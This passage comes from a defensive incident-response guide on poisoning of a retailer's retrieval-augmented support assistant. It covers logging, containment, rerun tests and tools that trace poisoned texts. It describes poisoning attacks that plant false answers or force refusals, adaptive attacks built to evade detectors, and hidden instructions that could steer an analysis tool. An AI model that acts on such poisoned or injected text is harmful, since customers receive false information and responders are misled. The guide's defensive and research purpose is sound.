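| Memory writes | Missing | Spans for memory operations, according to Leong |
| Tool calls | `tool_calls` | Name recommended, arguments and results opt-in |
| Ingestion record | Missing | Missing |

With the coalition's list, the retailer could find the sessions that received a certain page, but couldn't tell which version they received. OpenTelemetry could identify a single chunk if the company put chunk identifiers in the standard's document identifier fields, but the version would still be missing. OpenTelemetry's cache fields count tokens in the model provider's own cache, not reused answers.

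The defaults matter more than the missing fields, because OpenTelemetry leaves both the query and the list of retrieved documents out of a search span unless someone opts in. A company can therefore have tracing switched on and still have no retrieval log. Older installations may not have the span at all. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, dates it to version 1.40 of the conventions, and tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old format by default. The standard is also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August.

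Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is fine for measuring speed, but if the retailer kept one trace in ten, it would find only about one in ten of the affected sessions. It is safer to record every search in a separate retrieval log and use tracing for everything else.

### What the records cost to store

At 10,000 sessions a day, four queries per session and five chunks per query, the retailer's retrieval log grows by 200,000 rows a day. Each row fits in 100 bytes, including a 32-byte hash, if the query text is in a separate table. The log therefore grows by 20 MB a day, or 1.8 GB over 90 days.

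Storing the chunk's text in every row, at 2 KB each, would instead take 36 GB, almost all of it repetition, because popular chunks appear in thousands of rows. Storing each text once, keyed by its hash, takes 640 MB for the 320,000 current chunks. If 1% of the chunks change every day, 90 days of old versions add about 580 MB.

The answers take more space than the retrieval log. At 1 KB each, 40,000 answers a day come to 3.6 GB over 90 days. If the retailer used a reranker to choose five of 50 candidates per query, logging all 50 would increase the retrieval log to 18 GB.

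A company of this size can easily afford any of these amounts of storage, and even the wasteful version would fit on a cheap memory stick. Storing each text once starts to matter at a hundred times the traffic, when the choice is between 180 GB of rows and 3.6 TB of text.

### How long to keep them

Suppose the retailer keeps logs for seven days. When the team quarantines the chunks at 15:00 on 10 March, the oldest entry is from 15:00 on 3 March, 53 hours after the exposure window began. The team can't search the first 53 of the window's 221 hours (24%), when about 22,000 sessions took place.

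The gap also grows while the team works. If automatic deletion continues until the session list is due, at 14:00 on 11 March, the gap reaches 76 hours, or 34% of the window.

A 30-day log would easily have covered this incident. Ninety days is more cautious, though no public cases exist to check it against. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends setting retention objectives when designing the system but suggests no period. The identifiers take up little space, so privacy is the main reason not to keep them longer than 90 days.

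The ingestion record should last longer than the session logs, ideally as long as the knowledge base itself, because a text poisoned a year ago may still be live. The record also contains little about customers, so there is less privacy reason to delete it. Snapshots of the index need their own retention period.

### Privacy

Customers tell a support assistant their names, addresses and order numbers, and sometimes volunteer details about their health or finances. OpenTelemetry doesn't record queries, prompts, answers or tool arguments by default because they may contain sensitive information.

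The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than a purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that several legal duties assume there is a record of what a system retrieved. Its examples are the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, the limits in India's data protection law on the purposes for which data may be used, and court orders to hand over evidence. A retailer's support assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the main reason to log its retrievals is to be able to correct false answers. Lawyers should approve that purpose and the retention periods before logging starts.

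Pseudonymous session keys remove much of the risk. The log identifies each session by a key that is random or computed with a secret, and a separate table with tighter access links the key to a customer. The AI engineer can then count and grade sessions without learning who was in them, and customer service looks up names only when it needs to write to those customers. A plain hash of an email address is not a safe key, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and find the matches. Under the GDPR, these records remain personal data for a company that holds the linking table, so the other limits still apply.

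The company can also delete text earlier than identifiers. If the retailer kept questions and answers for seven days and identifiers for 90, it could still list every session that received a poisoned chunk during the 221 hours, but it couldn't see what the assistant had told customers in the first 53 hours. The table that connects keys to customers must last as long as the identifiers, or the team will have a list of sessions and no way to contact the customers affected. OpenTelemetry recommends a compatible arrangement for live systems, with the content stored separately under its own access controls and only a reference kept in the trace.

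Finally, declaring an incident should trigger a legal hold, which suspends routine deletion. The runbook needs a command that lets the incident commander start the hold immediately, because each hour of delay loses the oldest hour of logs. The hold should cover only records from the suspected window and end on a set date. Counsel will have to decide how to handle customers' requests to erase data under the hold.

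### Whether the records can be trusted

An attacker who can write to the knowledge base may be able to write to the logs too. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. Changing or removing an entry breaks every link after it, which anyone can detect by recomputing the chain.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured how much time such a chain adds in systems that include retrieval. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds with the protection and 0.24 without it. That is 93 times as long, but for the retailer's 200,000 rows it amounts to about four and a half seconds of computing a day. Checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, so checking 90 days of the retailer's log should take under four minutes. These are one developer's measurements of his own software. *Right to History* (2026), which logs the actions of AI agents in a similar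 way, found a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, mostly for writing to storage. Even that is short compared with the time a model takes to answer.

Nakrani acknowledges two weaknesses in the chain. Someone who controls the storage can alter an entry and recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. The chain also assumes that the software recorded events accurately.

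Deleting old entries breaks a chain as well. The retailer can avoid this by starting a new chain each day and deleting whole days as they expire. If the chain contains only hashes of the questions and answers, it can delete the text early without breaking the chain.

A company that runs its assistant on a vendor's platform may have to add much of this record-keeping itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates retrieval logging as ready to deploy on four large vendors' platforms, but none of the four offers cryptographic provenance for the documents in the knowledge base.

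Even sound provenance doesn't prove that a document is true. *RAGShield* (2026) describes a system that refuses unsigned documents at ingestion, which stops outsiders but is not enough against insiders. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) reports that against an insider with valid signing credentials, that check was no better than no defence. The retailer's attacker used a hijacked account, so the altered pages would have arrived under a real employee's name and passed the check. The author field would still be useful on 10 March, because responders could use it to find every other page that the account edited.

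## The first hour: confirming the attack and stopping the spread

At 14:00 on 10 March, the retailer has received one complaint, from a customer who paid to send back a coat. The customer has a screenshot of the assistant's answer that all returns are free. The answer cites the company's returns page, which does contain that claim. Over the next hour, the team has to decide whether to treat this as an attack, and it has to stop other customers from getting the same answer. It can do both before it knows who changed the page.

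### How an attack comes to light

Complaints arrive late, because a customer who hears that returns are free has no reason to object until the company charges for one days later. Staff who read chat transcripts may notice sooner, especially if the assistant cites a document for something they know to be false. Customer service should pass any such case to the AI engineer, with the time of the chat and the customer's exact wording, so the engineer can find the session.

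An unusual edit can reveal the attack before any customer sees the result. If an account that has never edited the returns pages changes three of them within minutes, someone should call the account's owner.

The retrieval log is another place to look for altered chunks. The retailer's searches return 200,000 chunks a day from an index of 320,000, so the average chunk comes up less than once a day. A chunk added yesterday that has already come up dozens of times is worth reading. Most such chunks will be harmless, because a genuine update to a popular page produces the same spike, but a person can read the top 20 each morning in a few minutes. The retailer's altered chunks would probably have been on that list on 2 March, though only a reader who knew the returns policy would have caught them.

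Conventional security monitoring is less likely to help because, as Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the Playbook Breaks*, attacks on AI systems need not involve malware, a stolen credential or a network intrusion. The retailer's attacker did use a stolen account, however, so that account's sign-in records are worth checking.

### Five explanations for one wrong answer

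OWASP recommends working out whether an event is an attack or a malfunction before formally declaring an incident. A wrong answer can have at least four causes besides poisoning, and responders can quickly distinguish some of them using the logs.

| Explanation | What the records contain | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | No retrieved chunk makes the claim | The rerun test below |
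| Model or prompt change | The chunks are correct, but the model or prompt template changed shortly before the wrong answers began | The same question on the old version |
| Outdated document | A chunk makes the claim and has not changed for months | The document owner, who knows when the policy changed |
| Honest editing error | A chunk has made the claim since a recent edit | The editor, who remembers the edit and can explain it |
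| Poisoning | A chunk has made the claim since a recent edit | The editor, who knows nothing about the edit or can't explain it |

A supplier may change a model without telling its customers. OWASP therefore suggests watching the model's answers to a fixed set of questions for sudden shifts, which can reveal such a change.

The engineer should phone the editor, because a message to a hijacked account may reach the attacker. For the same reason, the team shouldn't discuss the incident on the wiki. OWASP advises having a second channel, such as Signal, outside the company's own systems. A phone call won't always show which of the last two rows applies, since an insider who poisoned the page on purpose would also call it a mistake.

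### Rerunning the question with and without the text

The answer the customer received cites one page, but the retrieval log lists five chunks for that question, and four of them contain the claim that all returns are free. A chunk may not have caused the answer, even if the chunk is false and the answer cites it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that for up to 57% of citations in current systems, the model answers from what it learned in training and then adds the source.

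An engineer can test this directly:

1. Take the complete prompt for the customer's question from the logs, with the chunks as they read at the time, and the same model and settings.
2. Run it 20 times unchanged.
3. Run it 20 times with the suspect chunks removed and everything else the same.
4. Run it 20 times with no retrieved text at all.
5. Count the answers in each set that make the false claim.

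The engineer should do the runs in a test environment, where they can't write to the answer cache, save memories or issue refunds. Sixty model calls in parallel take a few minutes. If the company didn't log its prompts, the engineer can repeat the search and filter out the suspect chunks, though the index may have changed since.

*The Deterministic Horizon* expresses the comparison as a counterfactual attribution score for a document d and a claim c:

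CAS(d, c) = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

The retailer's assistant makes the false claim in 19 of 20 runs with the four chunks and in 0 of 20 without them, so the score is 0.95. If the chunks made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion tests. The score is still only a rough estimate, because a claim that appears in 0 of 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 14%.

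Twenty runs take longer than three but are much less likely to miss a poisoned text that produces the false claim only some of the time. If it did so 30% of the time, three runs would miss it about one time in three, while 20 runs would miss it less than one time in a thousand.

The engineer must remove all four chunks together. If only the cited chunk is removed, the other three still contain the claim that returns are free, so the answer stays the same and the cited chunk appears not to have caused it. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) describes the same problem with redundant evidence and handles it by removing similar passages as a group. Software can also trace the suspect texts automatically, as *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes, but in the first hour reading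 five chunks is quicker.

The runs without any retrieved text give a baseline. The model has no way to know this shop's policy, but many shops offer free returns, so it might guess that this one does. The three counts together narrow down the cause:

| With suspect text | Without it | Retrieval off | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely or never | Rarely or never | The suspect text |
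| Often | Often | Rarely or never | Another retrieved chunk makes the same claim |
| Often | Often | Often | The model or its standing instructions |
| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | An occasional hallucination, or a prompt that differs from the one the customer's session used |

For an agent, the engineer has to rerun the task from the suspect retrieval onwards, using simulated tools, rather than rerun only the last prompt. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) explains that a change to an early retrieval can alter the questions an agent asks later, and that reading through the agent's steps can't establish whether a suspicious one caused the final answer. If the agent still reaches the correct answer with the false text in place, it has recovered from it, which helps in judging severity.

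Meghnagi and colleagues note that the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next, so these runs measure how often the text produces the false claim but can't recreate the customer's conversation. Responders need the saved answer to see what this customer read.

Responders who use an AI tool to examine the suspect text face two further problems. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a model's safety guardrails may block the analysis of hostile content, and they suggest arranging access to another model in advance, such as an open-weight one in an isolated environment. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an instruction hidden in a poisoned text could also steer the tool's analysis.

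### Acting without proof of intent

The test proves that the four chunks cause the false answer, but not that anyone meant harm, because a careless edit with the same wording would produce the same 19 out of 20.

Trail of Bits argues in *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) that an automated algorithm cannot flawlessly determine whether a text is misleading or malicious, and that any sufficiently useful RAG system will end up indexing some texts that are. Finding out what the account holder did could take days.

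The team can contain the text without knowing whether the edit was an attack or a mistake. A false returns policy should stop reaching customers either way, and a quarantine is easy to reverse. NIST recommends applying an organisation's incident criteria to the known and *assumed* characteristics of an event, so the commander can declare a provisional incident based on the test. The assumption matters more for the next steps. The team corrects the page in either case, but if it assumes an attack, it also suspends the account and looks for other poisoned texts.

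Responders sometimes delay containment to learn more about an attacker, either leaving them alone for a while or diverting them to a controlled environment. NIST warns that this delay can be dangerous and advises consulting the legal department first. With a poisoned knowledge base, waiting would leave customers exposed to poisoned answers while the company watched. The company would probably learn little, since the attacker may have finished on 1 March.

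### Containment, from narrow to broad

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend a graduated containment strategy for each AI system that lets responders revoke an agent's access to one connector in minutes instead of taking down the whole application. The table shows one for the retailer. The speeds in it apply only if someone has already built and tested each control, because building one during an incident could take all day.

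| Measure | Speed | What it misses | What it breaks | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the chunk at query time | About a minute | Other chunks with the same claim, cached answers, memories | Almost nothing | AI engineer on call |
| Quarantine the document | 5 minutes | Other altered documents, the original on the wiki | True passages on the same page | AI engineer on call, with the commander's confirmation within a few hours |
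| Disable a source or collection | 5 minutes | Poisoned text elsewhere, cached answers | Every question that depends on the collection | Incident commander |
| Turn retrieval off | 5 minutes | Cached answers, memories | All answers specific to the company | Incident commander |
| Suspend tools and memory writes | 5 minutes | False answers in the chat, memories already saved | Refunds, order changes, personal preferences | AI engineer on call for payments, otherwise the commander |
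| Shut down the assistant | 5 minutes, plus the time to find staff | Answers already given, other systems that use the same index | Everything | Incident commander, after consulting legal and customer service |

Suspending tools can accompany any of the other measures. It makes no false answer true, but it stops the assistant from acting on one.

Turning retrieval off is risky because the assistant keeps answering without any company documents and may invent a returns policy. This step is safe only if the assistant also switches to a prompt that makes it refer policy questions to staff.

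Quarantining the altered pages causes a milder version of the same problem. Those pages held the correct returns policy before the attack, so the assistant has no policy to retrieve until someone restores them. In the meantime, it needs a fixed reply that sends customers asking about returns to a person.

According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, the superseded 2012 edition of the NIST guide gave six criteria for choosing a containment strategy: potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, service availability, the time and resources required, effectiveness, and duration. Duration is easy to forget in a hurry. The current edition's examples are an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours and a temporary one that must be removed within two weeks. Every block or suspension should have an end date and an owner. Otherwise, the retailer's assistant could still be refusing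 to discuss returns long after the incident is over.

Where only a platform supplier can operate a control, NIST suggests authorising outside providers in advance to contain certain types of incident for the organisation.

### Steps that every case needs

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies, including one of the vector database's state, before containment. Following this literally would leave the false text live while the copies are made. The engineer can instead block the text at query time, record the block, and then make the copies. The block doesn't alter the evidence because it filters search results without changing the index.

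1. **Block the suspect chunks at query time.** This stops new answers from using them and can stay in place until the restore.
2. **Freeze ingestion.** The freeze has to cover scheduled jobs as well as manual uploads. Genuine updates will wait too, so document owners need to know about it.
3. **Copy the evidence.** The copies should include the index, the documents with their edit history, all the session logs, the answer cache, the agents' memories and the current settings. With embeddings of 1,536 numbers per chunk, a common size, the retailer's index and 90 days of logs come to less than 10 GB.
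4. **Suspend the account behind the edit.** A new password is not enough if the attacker is still signed in, so the team must also end open sessions and cancel access tokens. It should then check what else the account could write to.
5. **Bypass the answer cache.** Clearing the cache also works once a copy exists, but a bypass is quicker to reverse. Either way, the assistant will be slower and cost more to run for a while.
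6. **Quarantine the documents.** This replaces the temporary filter with a lasting change, and by now the team has a copy of the index from before it.

The copies should be kept in read-only storage that the suspended account never had access to, with a hash of each file so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed. Someone should also record each action, who took it and when. NIST accepts a paper logbook, and notes that many incidents don't need formal chain-of-custody procedures because no prosecution will follow. A hijacked account might lead to prosecution, so it is safer to follow the procedures until counsel says otherwise.

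### What each choice costs

The retailer's assistant handles about 417 sessions an hour. About 25 of them (6%) depend on the returns collection, and in five or six of those, it would tell the customer that all returns are free.

| Choice | Sessions sent to staff per hour | Customers misinformed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the text live | 0 | 5 or 6 |
| Quarantine the four chunks | 5 or 6 | 0, if no other chunk makes the claim |
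| Disable the returns collection | About 25 | 0, if the false text is only in that collection |
| Shut down the assistant | About 417 | 0 |

For every customer it saves from a false answer, disabling the collection sends four or five more customers to staff than leaving the text live would. Shutting down the assistant sends about 76 more for every customer saved. When a customer wrongly expects a free return, the retailer has to pay some postage and handle an awkward conversation, which together cost perhaps a few times as much as answering a question by phone. Disabling the collection is therefore reasonable, but a shutdown is hard to justify.

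Quarantining the four chunks would disrupt less than either option, but the retailer can't yet be sure it has found every poisoned chunk. A sensible compromise is to quarantine the four at once and disable the returns collection until someone has read the rest of the collection. That could disrupt 25 sessions an hour for an afternoon.

This calculation changes if the false text can injure someone. Suppose a pharmacy has an assistant with the same traffic, and the attacker has doubled the maximum dose listed for a painkiller. Five or six people an hour now receive an answer that could put them in hospital, which is worse than any plausible number of phone calls. The commander should shut down the assistant on the first credible report, before the rerun test, because ten minutes of testing would expose about one more person. Disabling only the page on that painkiller would be risky, since whoever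 altered one dose may have altered others. People who can't get an answer may guess, so the closed assistant should display a pharmacist's phone number.

If the false text leads an agent to issue refunds, the money leaves before anyone reads the answer. The harm is also not limited by how often ordinary customers ask questions, because an attacker who knows what the text does can open hundreds of sessions and request a refund in each. The engineer on call should suspend the refund tool immediately, without waiting for a commander. The assistant can still answer questions about parcels, so this disrupts service much less than a shutdown would.

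### How containment fails

The most common mistake is probably deleting the poisoned chunks without stopping the next scheduled synchronisation. If the retailer's ingestion process reads the wiki every hour and an engineer deletes the four chunks from the index at 15:00, the process will index the false wording again from the wiki at 16:00. The new copies may have new chunk identifiers, in which case a block that lists the old ones won't catch them. A block on the content hash will catch them only if the text hasn't changed at all, even by a comma. Freezing ingestion and locking the three wiki pages prevents the false wording from being indexed again.

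Other copies of the index can keep serving the text. Large services often divide traffic among several replicas, and a block on one may reach the others late or not at all. The engineer may not notice if the system always sends each user to the same replica, because 20 correct answers in a row would all come from the one where the block worked. Each replica and the answer cache need separate tests.

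An engineer who deletes the altered pages and rebuilds the index in the first ten minutes stops the false answers but may also lose the pages' exact wording, their edit history and the times their chunks entered the index. Without them, the team can't run the test, search for similar texts, or tell a customer what the assistant's source said. For assistants with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI's containment measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which carry the same risk unless someone copies the data first.

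After containment, the engineer should watch the retrieval log for the hashes of the four chunks. Ten minutes without a match is weak evidence that the containment worked, because at five or six sessions an hour there is a 40% chance that nobody would have asked in that time. After a full hour of normal traffic, that chance is below 1%. If a hash does appear, the exposure window is still open, and the engineer can't use the time of the quarantine as its end.

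## Finding every poisoned text

By 15:00 on 10 March, the retailer has quarantined four chunks from three pages. It found them only because the system retrieved all four for one customer's question. The attacker may have changed other pages, on subjects that no customer has complained about. The AI engineer has until 18:00 to give the incident commander a first list of poisoned texts.

The engineer can search backwards from the wrong answer to the texts that could have produced it, or outwards from a known poisoned text to everything that arrived in the same way. Researchers have automated the backward search. It doesn't depend on who planted a text, but it covers only the question that someone reported. The outward search relies on the company's own records and can find poisoned texts about other subjects.

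### RAGForensics: judging one text at a time

RAGForensics, the system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts with a user's question and the wrong answer they received. It then works in rounds:

1. Retrieve the k texts closest to the question.
2. Give a language model the question, the wrong answer and one of the texts, and have it judge whether the text tries to induce that answer. Repeat for each text.
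3. Remove the texts that the model labels "yes" and keep count of those it labels "no".
4. Retrieve again from what remains, and stop when k different texts have the label "no".

The loop can end there because the assistant also retrieves k texts, so for this question it would now receive only texts that passed. At the retailer, the first round would flag four chunks and pass one. The second round would retrieve the passing chunk again, along with four new ones, and if all five passed, the search would end.

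The prompt instructs the judging model to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is correct. This works for a company's private facts, but RAGForensics therefore finds texts that *support* the reported answer, whether or not they are false. The model might well answer "yes" for a genuine page saying that returns are free in Ireland.

The tests used three sets of questions (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO) and three attacks: two versions of PoisonedRAG and one that plants instructions. For each combination, the researchers collected 50 wrong answers, with five poisoned texts behind each. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. Even a few misses can matter, since 6% to 12% of questions on HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, still got the attacker's answer after the flagged texts were removed.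 A more expensive judge doesn't always help. In one MS-MARCO test, GPT-4o missed 7.6% of the poisoned texts, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini missed none.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own system, RAGForensics, by adding a sentence to each poisoned text claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer. In a separate test, they put the correct answer itself into the text. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7% of the poisoned texts.

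### RAGOrigin: scoring texts against each other

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a later system from largely the same team. RAGOrigin first ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and decides how far down the ranking to look. To do this, it splits the ranking into segments of k texts and gives the assistant's model one segment at a time with the question. Another model checks whether each answer matches the reported wrong answer. The search stops when half of the segments tested have failed to produce that answer.

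At the retailer, chunks 1 to 5 would produce "returns are free" and chunks 6 to 10 would not, so the search would stop with ten chunks to examine. If the attacker had planted 12 chunks in the top 12 places, the first three segments would produce the false answer. RAGOrigin would then have to test three more segments, for a total of 30 chunks.

The search should go past the top k texts because a poisoned text ranked below them affects nobody until the team removes the ones above it and it moves up. When Zhang and colleagues limited the search to the top five, RAGOrigin missed up to 80% of the poisoned texts, depending on the attack.

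RAGOrigin then gives each text u three scores:

- **Embedding similarity, ES(u),** is how close the text lies to the question in the index.
- **Semantic correlation, SC(u),** is how well a small stand-in model can predict the words of the question after reading the text.
- **Generation influence, GC(u),** is how well the same model can predict the words of the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

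The last two are average log probabilities per token, the word fragments that models process. Since the three scores have different scales, RAGOrigin standardises each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then averages the results, marked here with a prime:

RS(u) = (ES′(u) + SC′(u) + GC′(u)) / 3

Finally, k-means, a standard clustering method, splits the texts into two groups by this score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. The engineer doesn't have to choose a threshold, which is useful because nobody knows how many texts the attacker planted. But k-means always makes two groups, so RAGOrigin will label some texts as poisoned even if none is. The engineer should therefore run RAGOrigin only after the rerun test has shown that retrieved text caused the answer.

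### How the two compare

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks on seven datasets, including one that combined three knowledge bases into 16.7 million texts. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed fewer than 1% of poisoned ones. Removing the texts it flagged reduced the attacks' success rate to 1% or less.

RAGForensics did almost as well against attacks that plant a specific false answer. It did much worse against Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison, which the researchers set up to make the assistant refuse to answer. It missed 54% to 87% of those poisoned texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the texts contain adversarial instructions that mislead the judging model and have no obvious connection in meaning to the refusal they cause. RAGOrigin doesn't need an obvious connection because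 it measures how likely the wrong answer becomes after a model has read the text.

The claim that all returns are free appears explicitly in the retailer's chunks, so either system should find them. RAGOrigin is the better choice if the complaint is that the assistant refuses to answer or does something unrelated to the text it retrieved.

The team also tested RAGOrigin against three attacks that assume the attacker knows how it works. The attacks added honest text, poison for a different question, or a string of characters optimised to lower two of the three scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin missed essentially none of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean ones. It also remained effective when users worded the question differently from the attacker, and when ten relevant texts per question were added to the store after the wrong answer but before the search.

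Searching is inexpensive. One search took about two seconds and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. The team used a server with eight data-centre GPUs, but a stand-in model with only half a billion parameters was nearly as accurate, so a company could probably manage with much less hardware.

The people who built both systems produced these results, using questions with short, public answers. A company's knowledge base is likely to contain old versions, regional exceptions and drafts that support the wrong answer even though no attacker planted them. Neither study tested for such documents.

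### Newer tracing methods

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a wrong answer to the exact words responsible. Its system, RAGCharacter, takes the logged prompt, masks one chunk at a time and reruns the model to find the chunk whose removal weakens the wrong answer most. It repeats this with sentences and phrases inside that chunk, then keeps halving the phrase with the largest effect until only a short span is left. Across five attacks and six models, the average overlap (F1, where 1 is a perfect match) between the span it found and the text the attacker planted was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO.

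This precision is useful when an attacker changes two sentences on a genuine page, as at the retailer, because the rest of the page is worth keeping. But a company that stores every version of a page can get the same information by comparing the current version with the previous one. RAGCharacter might also miss some of the retailer's poisoned text, because by default it runs at most three rounds of masking. Four of the retailer's chunks contain the same claim, so one could still produce the false answer after the third round.

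*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that can detect poisoning without a reported wrong answer. TRACE examines the texts retrieved for each question before the model answers. It calculates which words in each text most influence how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Yes, the answer is:", and keeps the words that recur across several texts. It then repeats the calculation with those words as the expected answer, and raises an alarm if influential words still recur. This process often reveals what the attacker wants the assistant to say.

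With settings that favoured detection, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics, and it was faster. With balanced settings, it detected about 88% and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. The most cautious settings reduced false alarms to 7.7%, which would still be about 3,100 a day at the retailer's 40,000 daily queries. On 17 questions for which at least three unpoisoned passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate with balanced settings was 39%. A well-kept knowledge base often repeats its policies on several pages, so a company could see many such false alarms.

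TRACE also requires computing gradients inside the model, which companies that rent a model through an API usually can't do. It could also miss a single poisoned text, because it looks for an answer that recurs across several texts. *ToxicRAG* writes poisoned texts that claim several authorities now agree on the attacker's answer, so a single document can suggest a consensus without the repetition TRACE relies on.

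### Poison that nobody has reported

RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter all start from a wrong answer that someone reported honestly. If the retailer's attacker had also changed the page on warranty claims, a search starting from the coat customer's question would miss it, because that page ranks far down the results for a question about returns. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case in which several attackers targeted the same question with different false answers. RAGOrigin correctly identified the texts behind the one answer that a user had reported, so the other attackers' texts would have stayed in the store.

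Some poisoned texts will probably never lead to a customer report. In Cui and Liu's tests, GPT-5-mini rarely gave the attacker's answer and declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time. Few customers would report "I don't know" as an attack. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin also can't trace untargeted poisoning, which makes the assistant give varied wrong answers instead of one the attacker chose.

Dishonest reports cause the opposite problem. If someone reports the true returns policy as an error, a tracing system will flag the true pages, and a team that deletes whatever the system flags will remove them, as the attacker intended. Zhang and colleagues recommend having a person verify the results. At the retailer, that is the document owner's job.

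### Searching outwards from one confirmed text

Once the team has confirmed one poisoned text, it can search for others with the same origin or similar content. This search requires only the ingestion record and the wiki's edit history, so the team can run it without a reported question.

| Search by | What the engineer looks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Every edit by the account that changed the text | Edits from other accounts |
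| Batch | Everything that the same ingestion run indexed | Texts that arrived in other runs |
| Source | Other texts from the same wiki section, shared folder, website or ticket queue | Poison that came in by another route |
| Time | Edits close to the known one, and all edits since the attacker first signed in | Texts planted before the earliest known access |
| Wording | Texts that share long runs of words with the poisoned one | Paraphrases |
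| Embedding | The chunks closest to the poisoned one in the index | False text on other subjects |

The customer's complaint identifies one poisoned document, the returns page that the assistant cited. The account that altered this page made 26 edits in the 30 days before the complaint. Three of them, all at about 09:00 on 1 March, changed returns pages: the cited page and the other two poisoned documents. The retrieval log had already listed those two, but it might have listed only one of the three if the customer had asked a narrower question, such as one about a faulty kettle. Checking the other 23 edits also shows whether the attacker changed pages on other subjects. The employee whose account was used can go through the list by phone, and the document owner should confirm the content.

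To search by wording, software can split each text into overlapping runs of five words and count how many of the poisoned passage's runs appear in other texts. A 30-word passage contains 26 such runs. If the attacker pastes it into another page and changes one word in the middle, 21 of the 26 runs still match, whereas a content hash would miss the copy.

The embedding search finds paraphrases, but most of its results will be accurate text on the same subject, such as "returns cost £4.95". It is best to give the nearest 50 chunks to the head of returns policy, who can tell which are false.

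The engineer should start a new search from each newly confirmed text. If the account search finds a page from a different source, the engineer should search that source too.

### Why a detector can't search the whole index

It may seem simpler to run a detector over everything. Suppose the retailer has one that catches every poisoned chunk and wrongly flags only 1% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged chunk really is poisoned depends on how rare poison is:

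P(poisoned | flagged) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of chunks that are poisoned, s is the share of poisoned chunks that the detector catches, and f is its false alarm rate. With s = 1 and f = 0.01, the result depends almost entirely on where the team looks:

| Where the detector runs | Chunks | Poisoned | Clean chunks flagged | Chance that a flagged chunk is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
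| The whole index | 320,000 | 4 | About 3,200 | 0.1% |
| Everything changed since 1 March | About 29,000 | 4 | About 290 | 1.4% |
| The batch from 10:00 on 1 March | About 500 | 4 | About 5 | 45% |
| The account's 26 edits | 60 | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 88% |

The second row assumes that 1% of chunks change each day, and the third that the batch contained 63 pages of average length.

At a minute per chunk, checking 3,200 false alarms would take one person 53 hours. To raise only one, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0003%, thousands of times lower than the worst rates in the published tests. The team can read all 60 chunks from the suspect edits in an hour, so it doesn't need a detector for them. A person who knows the policy is also less likely than a detector to miss a plausible falsehood.

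The published error rates also come from tests in which many of the texts were poisoned. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, a rival filter flagged no texts and was still 57% accurate, which is possible only if about 43% of the texts were poisoned. At the retailer, only 0.00125% of texts are poisoned. The tests therefore support using these systems on a short list of suspect texts, but they provide little evidence about screening a whole knowledge base.

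### Forged records and many accounts

The outward search fails if the attacker has forged the records, so the team should prefer evidence the attacker couldn't change. This includes hashes stored outside the system, the database's own write log, sign-in records from a separate identity provider, and old backups.

Even if every author field is false, the engineer can find suspect chunks by running the ingestion software again on the current source documents, in a test environment, and comparing the resulting hashes with those in the index. A chunk whose hash appears only in the index didn't come from the documents as they now stand. Some of these chunks will be harmless, because a page may have changed since the last ingestion run, but there should be few enough to read. This check wouldn't have caught the retailer's attacker, who edited the wiki itself.

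To find altered source documents, the engineer can compare the current versions with a backup from before the attack. This lists every change, no matter who appears to have made it. At the retailer, the list would contain about 29,000 chunks, which is too many for one person to read. If 20 document owners divided it, each would have about 24 hours of reading. They should start with prices, payments, returns and safety, where a false statement does the most harm.

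An attacker might also have made three edits, each from a different account. The account search would then find only one page at a time, though the accounts may share a sign-in address, device or creation date. This doesn't affect the tracing systems, which use only a text's content and effects. If RAGOrigin finds three poisoned pages for one question, each from a different account, the engineer can run a new account search on each account.

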